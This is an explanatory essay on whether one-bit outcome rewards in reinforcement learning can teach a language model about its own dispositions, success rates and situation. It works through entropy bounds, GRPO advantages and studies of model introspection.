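# Sparse outcome rewards: can a few bits per episode teach a language model about itself?

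## What is the objection, and what kind of self-knowledge is it about?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Developers train the model first on a huge body of human writing, then on examples of the answers they want. After that, most current models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

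In much of this scoring, the software returns a single number for each attempt, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning. Some researchers expect training on a model's own attempts to give it information about itself, such as which problems it tends to get wrong. The objection is that a 1 or a 0 is too little to teach anything so detailed.

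### One arithmetic problem, three ways of learning

The right answer to 5 + 2 × 3 is 11. A common wrong answer is 21, which comes from adding before multiplying.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next token of existing text. Suppose a worksheet in the data contains the line "5 + 2 × 3 = 11". After the equals sign, the model gives "11" some probability, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise that probability. It does the same for every other token on the worksheet, including those unrelated to arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same rule to text that developers choose. They write a worked solution or take one from a stronger model, and the model learns to predict every token of it.

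In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answer instead of copying a given solution. It might write "5 + 2 is 7, and 7 × 3 is 21". A checker compares the final number with 11 and returns 0. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, including all the reasoning and tool use in between. An outcome reward is the score at the end of an episode, while a process reward scores the steps along the way. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses a path-finding task in which the model receives an outcome reward only if the whole path is valid, while a process reward gives credit for individual moves. A model's pass rate on a problem is the probability that the current model succeeds at it.

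What does the training do with the 0? Researchers in this field treat the model as a policy, a rule π that gives each complete response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) sets the problem up this way, with the highest expected reward as the goal. When rewards are 1 or 0, expected reward is just the average pass rate. The basic policy gradient method, REINFORCE, climbs towards that goal by moving the weights, after each sampled response, in the direction

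A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of weight change that most quickly makes the response y more likely. A is the advantage, the reward minus some baseline. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method, uses the mean reward from a group of attempts at the same problem as its baseline. Suppose the model tries 5 + 2 × 3 eight times and gets the correct answer, 11, twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation (*Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, 2025). Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts had failed or all had succeeded, every reward would have equalled the mean and the group would have provided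 no training signal.

The same advantage applies to every token of an attempt. In the wrong answer above, the update therefore makes the correct step, 7 × 3 = 21, less likely along with the mistake one step earlier. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post on training methods by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a model that wrongly answers "21" learns only that the answer was wrong, not whether the error was in the order of operations or the arithmetic. The post compares this to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is who won.

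Training is on-policy when the current model generates the training text, as in the eight attempts above, and off-policy when the text comes from somewhere else, as in pretraining and most SFT. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A checker's verdict on a problem with a 50% pass rate therefore carries one bit. The verdict on a problem that the model almost always solves carries much less, because it is easy to guess.

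### Why training on its own output might teach a model about itself

Pretraining does little to reward a model for keeping track of its own behavior. The next token is always the one in the training text, whatever the model predicted, so the model's outputs don't change what it reads next. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, uses the term "consequence-blind" for this. In on-policy training, the model's outputs become part of its later input. Once it has written "5 + 2 is 7", everything it writes afterward is conditioned on that line, and the reward depends on what it does with it. Information about its own habits can therefore help it earn reward. If a model tends to make mistakes on long multiplications, and its weights encode some information about this tendency, it can check the product or call a calculator before a mistake loses it the reward. Episodes in which it does so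 succeed more often, so the policy gradient makes them more frequent. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) make the general point in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model that produces its own responses can benefit from recognizing that it is doing so.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that opens with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A predictive model is trained on players who choose at random, then asked for the moves of a player who wins. Random players who open with a heart win half their games, while those who open with a diamond win only a quarter, because they need two more diamonds. Two-thirds of winners therefore opened with a heart, so the model opens with a heart two times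 in three. It picks its opening as if a random player were going to finish the game. That is a mistake, because after a diamond the model itself would always play two more diamonds and win.

Retraining the model on its own games shrinks the error. Its diamond openings now always win, so if each round of training uses only the model's latest games, their share rises from a third to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to optimal play.

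This is a good reason to expect some pressure towards self-modeling, but a weak reason to expect a detailed self-model. After retraining, the model's opening fits its own later play, but nothing in the game requires the model to hold that fact in a form it could report or use in a different game. It's also unclear how much of the effect needs reinforcement learning, since Asvin G. and Lindsey found signs that models recognize their own text after SFT alone. Self-modeling may also arise in other ways. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, another forum post, argues that post-training rewards a model for anticipating its users, including what they expect of the model. That argument fits training on human preferences better than training with a checker for sums.

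### Dispositions, success and situation

A self-model here means information that a model has about itself and can use or report. Dividing this information by subject is useful because the argument from reward applies to some subjects more than others.

Dispositions are what a model tends to do, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer because a user pushed back. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ask models questions like this and compare the replies with measured rates. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, showed Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 a programming exercise and asked how likely its code was to call any of a list of built-in functions. The model put the probability at 0.92, but only one of its five sampled solutions did so. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a success from Betley and colleagues,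 in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

Knowledge of success is a model's knowledge of what it gets right. Zeng and colleagues ask for it directly with the question "How likely are you to answer this correctly?" The model above solved 5 + 2 × 3 in two of eight attempts, so a good reply would be about 25%.

Situation covers what the model is, how its developers trained it and how people are using it now. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* separates general information about the world, such as how machine learning works, from "self-locating" information, such as which system the model is, which lab it is at and which reward it is being trained on. A model could have read a great deal about language models without connecting any of it to itself. The sentence "I'm GPT-4, a language model trained by OpenAI" is about situation, but Carlsmith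 notes that a model might produce it only because it is the expected response to a certain kind of question.

An outcome reward on arithmetic directly records the model's success. It reflects only some of the model's dispositions, since a habit of skipping steps affects the score but a habit of flattering the user probably doesn't. It is even less connected to the model's situation, because the checker gives the same reward whichever company built the model. Different tasks would change this. Carlsmith argues that an assistant that schedules appointments and answers email needs to know the time, its user and its own capabilities, but that such awareness is less clearly necessary for coding.

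Knowledge of internal states is a separate matter. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, asks models which of their internal sub-networks was most active at a given word. Standard training never shows a model the answer to such a question, so according to Geiping the model can learn only implicit associations about its own workings. Someone could doubt that models have any such access and still think they have self-models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that judge the limits of their own knowledge through separate self-modeling circuits, without introspecting on their activations. Zeng and colleagues likewise count a self-report as accurate if it matches what the model does, however the model arrived at it.

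### The objection in premises

1. An episode that ends in a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit, however many tokens the model generated to earn it.
2. A detailed self-model, accurate across many tasks and circumstances, takes a great many bits to specify.
3. So training on outcome rewards cannot be the source of a detailed self-model.

Nobody appears to have published the objection in quite this form. It combines general arguments about reinforcement learning and applies them to self-models instead of skills.

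Premise 1 has the best support. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that a policy gradient learns only through the advantage, which carries a roughly constant number of bits per episode, whereas in supervised learning the number grows with the length of the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning provided less than one bit per 10,000 generated tokens on the long reasoning problems of the time, and less than one per million on the longest tasks with tools. The essay also predicts that reinforcement learning will deepen the abilities that developers train and do little for the rest. Applied to self-knowledge, this suggests a milder and perhaps more plausible objection, that a model could learn where it fails at mathematics but nothing about how it responds to flattery. The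 essay adds that a limit on the available information doesn't determine how much a model actually learns.

Premise 2 is vaguer, because "detailed" could mean very different amounts of information. A table of a model's pass rates on a thousand kinds of problem, each sorted into one of ten bands, would take up to about 3,300 bits. The fact that the model is unreliable at long multiplication would take only a few. The closest thing to a published version of the premise is a blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which accepts that reinforcement learning supplies few bits but argues that they are well targeted. On this view, reinforcement learning works when the required behaviour is only a few bits away from what the pretrained model already does, and fails at something like learning a language from scratch. The post doesn't consider which of these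 two cases a self-model resembles.

Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if the reward is the sole way for information about the model to enter the weights during this training. That is far from obvious when the model is generating all the text. Four replies address other weak points in the objection. Long rollouts may help, because a long episode contains many of the model's own mistakes and recoveries as well as a verdict on them. Process rewards avoid premise 1 by scoring individual steps or tokens, so one episode can supply many bits. Developers also run millions of episodes, which may make up for how little information each one supplies. Finally, pretraining may already have put most of the self-knowledge in place, which would leave reinforcement learning only the much easier job of bringing it out.

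## How many bits can one episode supply?

The suspicion that rewards carry little information is older than the current way of training language models. At the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he described unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data) as the bulk of the cake, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. In *A Path to AI*, slides from January 2017, LeCun (2017) gave the number of bits the machine predicts per sample in each kind of learning. In pure reinforcement learning it predicts an occasional reward, which is "a few bits for some samples". In supervised learning it predicts a category or a few numbers, which is 10 to 10,000 bits. In unsupervised learning it predicts whole pieces of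 its input, such as the next frames of a video, which is millions of bits. LeCun (2019) kept the figures but renamed unsupervised learning "self-supervised".

The slides also quote an argument by Geoffrey Hinton that shows why the number of bits matters. The brain has about 10^14 synapses and a human life lasts about 10^9 seconds, so Hinton argues that the brain needs around 10^5 constraints per second, which only perception could supply. Similarly, an occasional score won't provide enough information to set the billions of weights in a large network.

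This is a rough count, though, because it measures the size of what the machine has to predict, not how much of that ends up in the weights. LeCun himself called the millions of bits "unreliable". A proper bound requires specifying what the bits are information about.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

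H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Sixteen equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 4 bits, because four yes-or-no questions, each halving the list, are enough to find the right one. For a verdict of 1 or 0 with pass rate p, the formula becomes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces the entropy of X. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) uses the same definition to measure how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment.

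Suppose someone who can't do arithmetic knows only that the checker for the earlier sum, 5 + 2 × 3, accepts one of sixteen equally likely numbers. Their uncertainty is 4 bits. The model answers 21 and the checker returns 0, which leaves fifteen candidates and log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91 bits of uncertainty. If the checker had returned 1, no uncertainty would have remained. The probability of a 0 is 15/16, so the average uncertainty after the verdict is 15/16 × 3.91 ≈ 3.66 bits. The verdict therefore supplies about 0.34 bits on average.

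The binary entropy formula gives the same 0.34 bits for a pass rate of 1/16 because, once the model has written its answer, the answer key alone determines the verdict. Any uncertainty about the verdict is therefore uncertainty about the key.

### The bound, line by line

*LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and Thinking Machines published in September 2025, applies this to a policy gradient. The unknown is the reward function R, the whole rule by which the checker scores answers. A hypothetical observer knows the model's current weights and everything that has happened in training so far (the history), but knows R only through past rewards. How much could this observer learn about R from one more weight update?

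The update from one episode is the REINFORCE product of the advantage A and the direction S that makes the response y more likely:

G = S × A, where S = ∇ log π(y | x)

Given the history, S is independent of R. The model samples y from its own probabilities without seeing the answer key, and the training software computes S from y and the weights. The checker plays no part in either step. S can contain a great deal of information about the model and about the text it wrote, but it contains none about R:

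I(S; R | history) = 0

Next comes the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. It states that no calculation on a piece of data can add information about where the data came from. Anyone who has S and A can multiply them to get G, so G can't reveal more about R than the pair does:

I(G; R | history) ≤ I((S, A); R | history)

The information in a pair equals the information in its first member plus whatever the second adds once the first is known. Since S contributes nothing,

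I((S, A); R | history) = I(A; R | S, history)

Finally, no variable can reveal more about anything else than its own entropy. Someone who could already predict A exactly would learn nothing from seeing it. So

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, its entropy is at most log₂ B bits. Two values give at most 1 bit, and a ten-point grade would give at most about 3.3 bits. This limit doesn't depend on the number of weights or the length of the response, so the limit per token falls as episodes get longer.

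The assumption most open to challenge is that S and R are independent. This holds for a model that works through a sum on its own, but not for a coding model that can run the checker's own tests halfway through an episode. The test results reveal something about R, and everything the model writes afterward depends on them, so S carries information about R before any reward arrives.

Eight attempts at a problem, each given a reward of 1 or 0, supply at most eight bits in total, even after GRPO normalises the rewards against the group baseline. The normalised advantage of a single attempt can take fifteen different values, depending on whether it succeeded and how many of the eight did. Fifteen values could encode up to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, but the extra values only reflect the rewards for the other seven attempts. Adding up 3.9 bits for each of the eight would therefore count every reward several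 times.

### What the pass rate does to the figure

A 1-or-0 reward supplies at most one bit, and most verdicts supply less. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* attributes the standard comparison with supervised learning to the philosopher Toby Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel compares how the two signals vary with the pass rate. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, seeing that answer provides −log₂ p bits, a measure of how surprising it was. The verdict on the model's own attempt provides H(p) bits on average.

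| Pass rate | Bits from the verdict | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |

The columns move in opposite directions. A weak model can learn a lot from a worked answer but almost nothing from another report that it failed. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, the correct answer supplies nearly 900 times as many bits as the verdict.

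On average, the verdict on a sampled answer can never supply more information than the correct answer, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out the verdict. Suppose the chances that the key is 11, 21 or 10 are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model samples its answers with the same probabilities. Seeing the key then supplies 1.49 bits on average, and the verdict on a sampled answer supplies 0.91. The earlier formulas seem to favour reinforcement learning above a pass rate of 0.5 because they compare an average with a single case. At a pass rate of 0.9, they give 0.47 bits for the verdict and only 0.15 for the correct answer, but the 0.47 averages over success and failure, while the 0.15 is the surprise in the one case where the model's most likely answer turns out to be right.

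Patel plots the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives his argument much of its force. With a one-token answer and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an untrained model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 1, a pass-or-fail verdict is worth at least half a bit at pass rates between 11% and 89%, more than three-quarters of the axis, so reinforcement learning looks fine. Patel objects that training doesn't move along this axis at a steady speed. He reads scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, as implying that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then take as much computation as going from 1 in 10 to near-certainty. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold step the same width, and the half-bit region fills less than a fifth of it,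 all near the end.

That reading of scaling laws is debatable. They mostly describe prediction loss, which isn't the same as a pass rate. For a model that is already good, the error rate may instead fall by a constant factor with each increase in computation, so going from a 90% pass rate to 99% could take as much computation as getting to 90%. Even without a scaling law, a model that started from nothing on a hard task would spend most of its training at pass rates where a verdict carries almost no information.

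Language models avoid much of this problem because they are pretrained first. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives the same problem as one reason for "mid-training", in which developers train on text that resembles the target task so that some attempts succeed once reinforcement learning begins. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) tries to keep the pass rate near the most informative value, which it derives as exactly 0.5. In a group of eight attempts, four successes give 1 bit per attempt, two give 0.81, and either one or seven give 0.54.

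### Eight attempts at the same sum

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* treats the N attempts in a group as independent, so their joint entropy is N × H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of one attempt. For the group in which two of eight attempts at 5 + 2 × 3 gave the right answer, that is 8 × 0.81 ≈ 6.5 bits.

This greatly overstates the information about R. Suppose the eight answers were 11 twice, 21 four times, 10 once and 30 once. Identical answers must receive the same verdict, and at most one of the four numbers can be right. For an observer who has read the answers, only five outcomes are possible: the checker accepts 11, 21, 10, 30 or none of them. Five possible outcomes can supply at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits.

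If a problem has one correct answer and the group contains M distinct answers, the verdicts carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits. M can't exceed the number of attempts, K, so eight attempts give at most 3.2 bits and sixteen give at most 4.1. Doubling the number of attempts raises this limit by less than one bit. The verdicts reach the limit only when all M + 1 possible patterns are equally likely. If sixteen answers are equally likely to be correct and the group tries four of them, the verdicts carry only about 1.3 bits, because most likely none of the four is correct.

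This limit doesn't apply to tasks with many correct answers. If the model has to write a program that sorts a list, any combination of eight different programs might pass. That gives 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, so the ceiling goes back up to eight bits, or one per attempt. In practice the figure will be lower, since programs with the same bug tend to fail together. How accurate "one bit per episode" is depends on the task. For arithmetic with a single right answer and a model that keeps repeating itself, it is an overestimate.

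### Why billions of coordinates don't help

A reward is a single number, but the update it causes has one coordinate for every weight in the network. When the Thinking Machines argument appeared, researchers disputed whether such a large vector could contain so little information.

It can. Once the model has written its answer, the observer can compute all of the billions of coordinates of S before the checker runs. In the group of eight above, suppose the observer also knows the other seven verdicts, which include one success. If the last attempt fails, the group has one success and that attempt's update is about −0.4 × S. If it succeeds, the group has two and the update is about 1.7 × S. The observer can therefore compute both possible updates in full before the verdict arrives, and the verdict only determines which one is used.

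Breaking the response into tokens makes no difference either. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, compares two ways of computing the gradient. One treats the whole response as a single action, and the other treats every token as an action and multiplies its gradient by the sum of the rewards still to come. If the only reward arrives at the end, that sum is the same for every token, and the two calculations give identical results:

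R(y) × (∇ log π(y₁ | x) + ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …)

Here R(y) is the score of response y. Length does add noise. The variance of this sum contains a term for each token and a covariance for each pair of tokens. A response of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length. Jang wrote the note to correct his earlier statement, in which he attributed the growth to treating tokens as separate actions.

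*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) concludes that policy gradients credit each token by the bits it produces, but it uses "bits" in a different sense, so this doesn't contradict the points above. If the model's chance of success at some point in its reasoning is p, the number of bits "still owed" is −log p. At a pass rate of 0.25, that number is two before the model starts writing. If the model begins with "2 × 3 is 6" and its chance of success rises to 0.5, the number falls to one, so that step has produced one bit. If it begins with "5 + 2 is 7" and its chance drops to 0.05, the number rises to 4.3.

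The paper proves that when the reward comes only at the end, a step's advantage equals the change it makes in the probability of success. It also shows that GRPO assigns this kind of credit through the statistics of its groups. Good steps are therefore rewarded on average, even though every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. But telling good steps from bad ones takes many attempts, because each attempt's reward supplies little information. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that only a small fraction of token positions carry the useful signal, and argues that this makes the method wasteful.

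### The price of a good example

Supervised fine-tuning looks much better in the table. At a pass rate of 0.001, a correct solution supplies about 10 bits and a verdict about 0.01. Could developers get the 10 bits by sampling from the model until it produces a correct solution, then fine-tuning on that solution?

At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, a success supplies about 10 bits, but the model needs 1,000 attempts on average to find one, so it gains only 0.01 bits per attempt. By the entropy formula, an average verdict at this pass rate carries 0.0114 bits, of which 0.0100 come from the rare successes and 0.0014 from the failures. Fine-tuning only on the successes discards the bits from the failures. A successful solution may run to thousands of tokens, and the model trains on all of them, but because the model wrote them itself, they add no information about R beyond the fact that the checker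 accepted the result. A solution from a human expert or a stronger model is a more efficient source of information because someone else has already done the searching.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that if the density of the training signal were what mattered, repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts should easily beat a policy gradient, yet in practice it does worse. The post's explanation is that learning to predict every token drowns the useful signal in noise. The count above explains why this kind of fine-tuning had no advantage to begin with, but why it does worse is less clear. The cause could be noise or the discarded failures, and the post doesn't offer an experiment that would separate them.

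### An upper bound, and for one family of methods

*LoRA Without Regret* states that H(A) is a ceiling, and that it drops to zero for a model that never earns a reward. The information actually gained can be far below this ceiling even when the model is rewarded regularly. Suppose the checker has accepted 11 once. An observer who remembers the history now knows the key for that sum and can learn nothing more about R from later verdicts on it. The pass rate may still be 25%, with a verdict entropy of 0.81 bits, but that entropy now comes entirely from not knowing which answer the model will sample. Further updates can raise the pass rate from 25% to 95% without adding any information about the answer key. The bound therefore limits how much an update can depend on the unknown reward function, not how far it can change the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can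 only make small changes.

The bound also doesn't cover reinforcement learning in general. Thinking Machines suggests that the one-bit figure may apply only to policy gradients, and contrasts these with model-based methods, in which an agent also learns to predict what it will observe. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) builds its framework around agents of this broader kind. They can learn from each observation they receive, and the reward is a function of their actions and observations. In one example, an agent asks "How can I help you?" and a person replies that they want to replace a light bulb. That reply contains far more than one bit, and an agent that trains on predicting replies can learn from it whether or not the conversation ends well. REINFORCE has no term for predicting replies. The reply enters the model's context and affects what it writes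 next, but the update scores only the model's own text. Scoring that text token by token would also remove the one-bit limit, if someone could supply the scores.

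## Does a limit on bits about the reward limit what a model can learn about itself?

The bound that Thinking Machines derived has a single unknown, the reward function R. The observer in the derivation already knows the model's weights, and the weights determine how likely the model is to give any response to any prompt. Let D be a fact about the model's dispositions, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer in a fixed set of test conversations. An observer who knows the weights θ and can compute without limit has no uncertainty about D:

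H(D | θ) = 0

A model's weights already contain the information about its dispositions, so an update has no uncertainty about them to reduce. The bound therefore doesn't restrict what the model can learn about its dispositions. This follows from Thinking Machines' definitions, although they don't discuss self-knowledge and nobody seems to have published the argument.

On its own, this is little help to a model that can't answer questions about itself, because weights can imply an answer that the network can't work out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in mathematics. The question 5 + 2 × 3 determines its answer, so the answer has zero entropy given the question, even for a model that always gets it wrong. Such a model lacks the ability to extract the answer, and training can improve that ability without adding any information in Shannon's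 sense. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues more generally that computation alone can create information for an observer with limited computing power. A limit on incoming bits therefore doesn't necessarily limit what a model can use.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Mao and colleagues tested an extreme case by assigning rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct. They used two saved copies of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, one from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Both copies trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. When they trained on responses written by the earlier copy, the later copy's best run went from 13.5% accuracy to 80%, while the earlier copy never finished above 9.5%.

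The average gains are much smaller, at 4.5 and 0.6 percentage points. Picking the best of 16 runs also requires someone to check the answers, and that choice can supply up to 4 bits about correctness. But both copies received the same rewards, so the difference between them must come from what each copy already contained.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards sometimes help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark during pretraining. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used freshly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. But Mao and colleagues found that random rewards also produced gains on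 synthetic problems, so leaked test questions can't fully explain the effect. None of these experiments measured self-knowledge, but they suggest that an update can, though not reliably, make a model's existing abilities more usable without conveying anything about the right answers. An informative reward is still needed to tell useful changes from useless ones.

### Selecting a read-out or storing a table

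How much information a model needs from the reward to learn about itself depends on what it already contains. Here, a read-out means any part of the network that computes a quantity from the model's internal activity and uses it to influence what the model writes next. Suppose a pretrained model contains 1,024 read-outs, one of which tracks how likely the model is to make a mistake in a long multiplication. Training only has to determine which read-out should control whether the model checks its work. That choice takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, however many weights the read-out uses, because pretraining has already built it.

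Suppose instead that no such read-out exists and the model has to memorise its pass rates. For 10,000 kinds of problem, with each pass rate in one of eight bands, the model must store 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 bits. At a maximum of one bit per episode, this takes at least 30,000 episodes, compared with at least ten for selecting the read-out.

Ten episodes is far too optimistic. If the right read-out raises the pass rate only from 50% to 60%, a pass is weak evidence that the model used it. Even if each episode could test half of the remaining candidates at once, the result would supply only about 0.007 bits about which half contains the right one, and the selection would take around 1,400 episodes. Testing one read-out at a time would take far longer, since 1,023 of the 1,024 make no difference. But noise also slows down learning the table, which requires 3,000 times as many bits as the selection.

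Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, draw a similar distinction between elicitation and teaching for supervised examples. They also argue that a single yes-or-no label can supply more than one bit. If a learner chooses between m rules and only one of them fits the label, that label removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty. This is true in the lucky case but not on average. Similarly, a success at a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 supplies about 10 bits, but the average verdict at that rate supplies only about 0.01. A verdict still supplies at most one bit on average, but selection needs only a few bits in total.

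*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation* (2026) argues against equating reinforcement learning with selecting and supervised fine-tuning with storing. Supervised training on good demonstrations can give a model behaviour that it would never have produced by itself, but it can also just make existing behaviour more likely, as reinforcement learning can. Whether a self-model needs selecting or storing is therefore a separate question for dispositions, success and situation.

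### Dispositions

For dispositions, the case for selection depends on models having some access to their own behaviour that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own hypothetical responses, such as what the second character of a response would be. Llama 3.1 70B then predicted its own behaviour on unseen tasks with 48.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same kind of facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour with only 31.8% accuracy, and giving it more than 10,000 examples made little difference. Llama should have had no advantage if the examples had been the only source of information.

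Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself: it works out what it would write, then computes the property it was asked about. If so, the training examples mostly taught the model to apply an existing ability to questions about itself. Because the training was supervised, the experiment is better evidence of what the weights contain than of whether a reward would bring it out.

A tiny change to the weights can be enough for a model to describe its new behavior correctly. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to prefer risky gambles using a rank-1 LoRA on a single layer. The model then correctly described its preference for risk in every test answer, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. Adding one fixed vector to the model's activations had the same effect.

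But these self-descriptions were narrow. The vectors for risky gambles and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and using the risk vectors in the insecure-code test produced accurate self-descriptions at most 22% of the time. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites work in which such effects weakened when the behaviour appeared only after a trigger. We would expect this if the vector simply pushes everything the model writes towards risk, including its choices and its self-descriptions. Such a push is easy to learn, but it wouldn't enable a model to accurately describe behaviour that varies with circumstances.

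The objector can go further and argue that most dispositions have no useful read-out. Blandfort and Pawar offer a reason, which they present as an interpretation, not a finding. While a model processes a prompt, its internal activity represents what it is about to write, but not how often it would give in to pushback over a thousand conversations. That rate exists only in how the weights behave across all those conversations, so training has no internal representation of it to connect to a report and can only store an association between a type of situation and a number.

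One of their experiments fits this account. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 30,000 questions about its own single responses, and its accuracy on such questions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates of behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They also propose asking a model about each of many prompts separately, averaging the answers, and comparing that average with the model's answer to a single question about the overall rate. If the average is more accurate, the model has access to its likely behaviour on each prompt but lacks a way to combine this information into an overall rate.

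So the objection looks wrong about what a model will do with its current prompt, at least when the response is short. Binder and colleagues' models couldn't predict features of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review. A weaker version of the objection still holds for how often a model does something across many situations. The weights determine the answer, but the model may need a lot of computation to work it out, and memorising many such rates would take as many bits as the objector claims.

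### What a reward can select

A model can also have a read-out and not use it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how, over repeated sampling, a policy gradient accumulates the features of responses that correlate with reward, while unrelated variation cancels out. The paper offers this as an explanation of why reinforcement learning works well with very small updates. But the same mechanism also supports the objector, because training on sums doesn't reward a model for using a read-out of its tendency to flatter users.

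Even relevant self-knowledge may not increase a model's reward. Suppose half of a model's tasks are short sums, which it always gets right, and half are long multiplications, which it gets right 40% of the time. It also has a calculator that never fails. Without the calculator, its average reward is 0.7. With the calculator, its average reward is 1, whether it uses the calculator for every task or only for the multiplications, so knowing its own weakness brings no extra reward. If each use of the calculator reduces the reward by 0.1, the average is 0.9 when the model always uses it and 0.95 when it uses it only for multiplications. That difference of 0.05 per task creates some pressure towards self-knowledge.

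That pressure affects how the model does its tasks, not what it says about itself. A model could use the calculator at the right moments and still tell a user that it is excellent at arithmetic, because no reward depended on that statement. Outcome rewards could therefore produce a self-model, meaning information about itself that the model uses, while leaving its self-reports as poor as before. I expect developers who want accurate self-reports will need tasks that reward accurate self-reporting.

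### Success

A model's pass rate depends on its own probabilities and on the checker:

p(x) = Σ π(y | x) × R(x, y)

The sum runs over all possible responses y to the problem x, and R(x, y) is 1 if the checker accepts y. The weights determine π but not R. Binder and colleagues make this point when they compare their work with research on whether models know what they know. They asked about simple features of the model's output, whereas being right depends on an objective truth that the model can't access directly.

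In the earlier group of eight attempts at 5 + 2 × 3, the model answered 11 twice, 21 four times, and 10 and 30 once each. Suppose those shares are its true probabilities. A perfect read-out of them would narrow the model's pass rate to 25%, 50%, 12.5% or zero, depending on which answer the checker accepts. Learning which of these four pass rates is correct could take up to 2 more bits. In arithmetic, a more capable model could work this out from the question. If the task is to write a program that passes a company's hidden tests, the model can't calculate exactly what the tests require, so that information has to come from outside.

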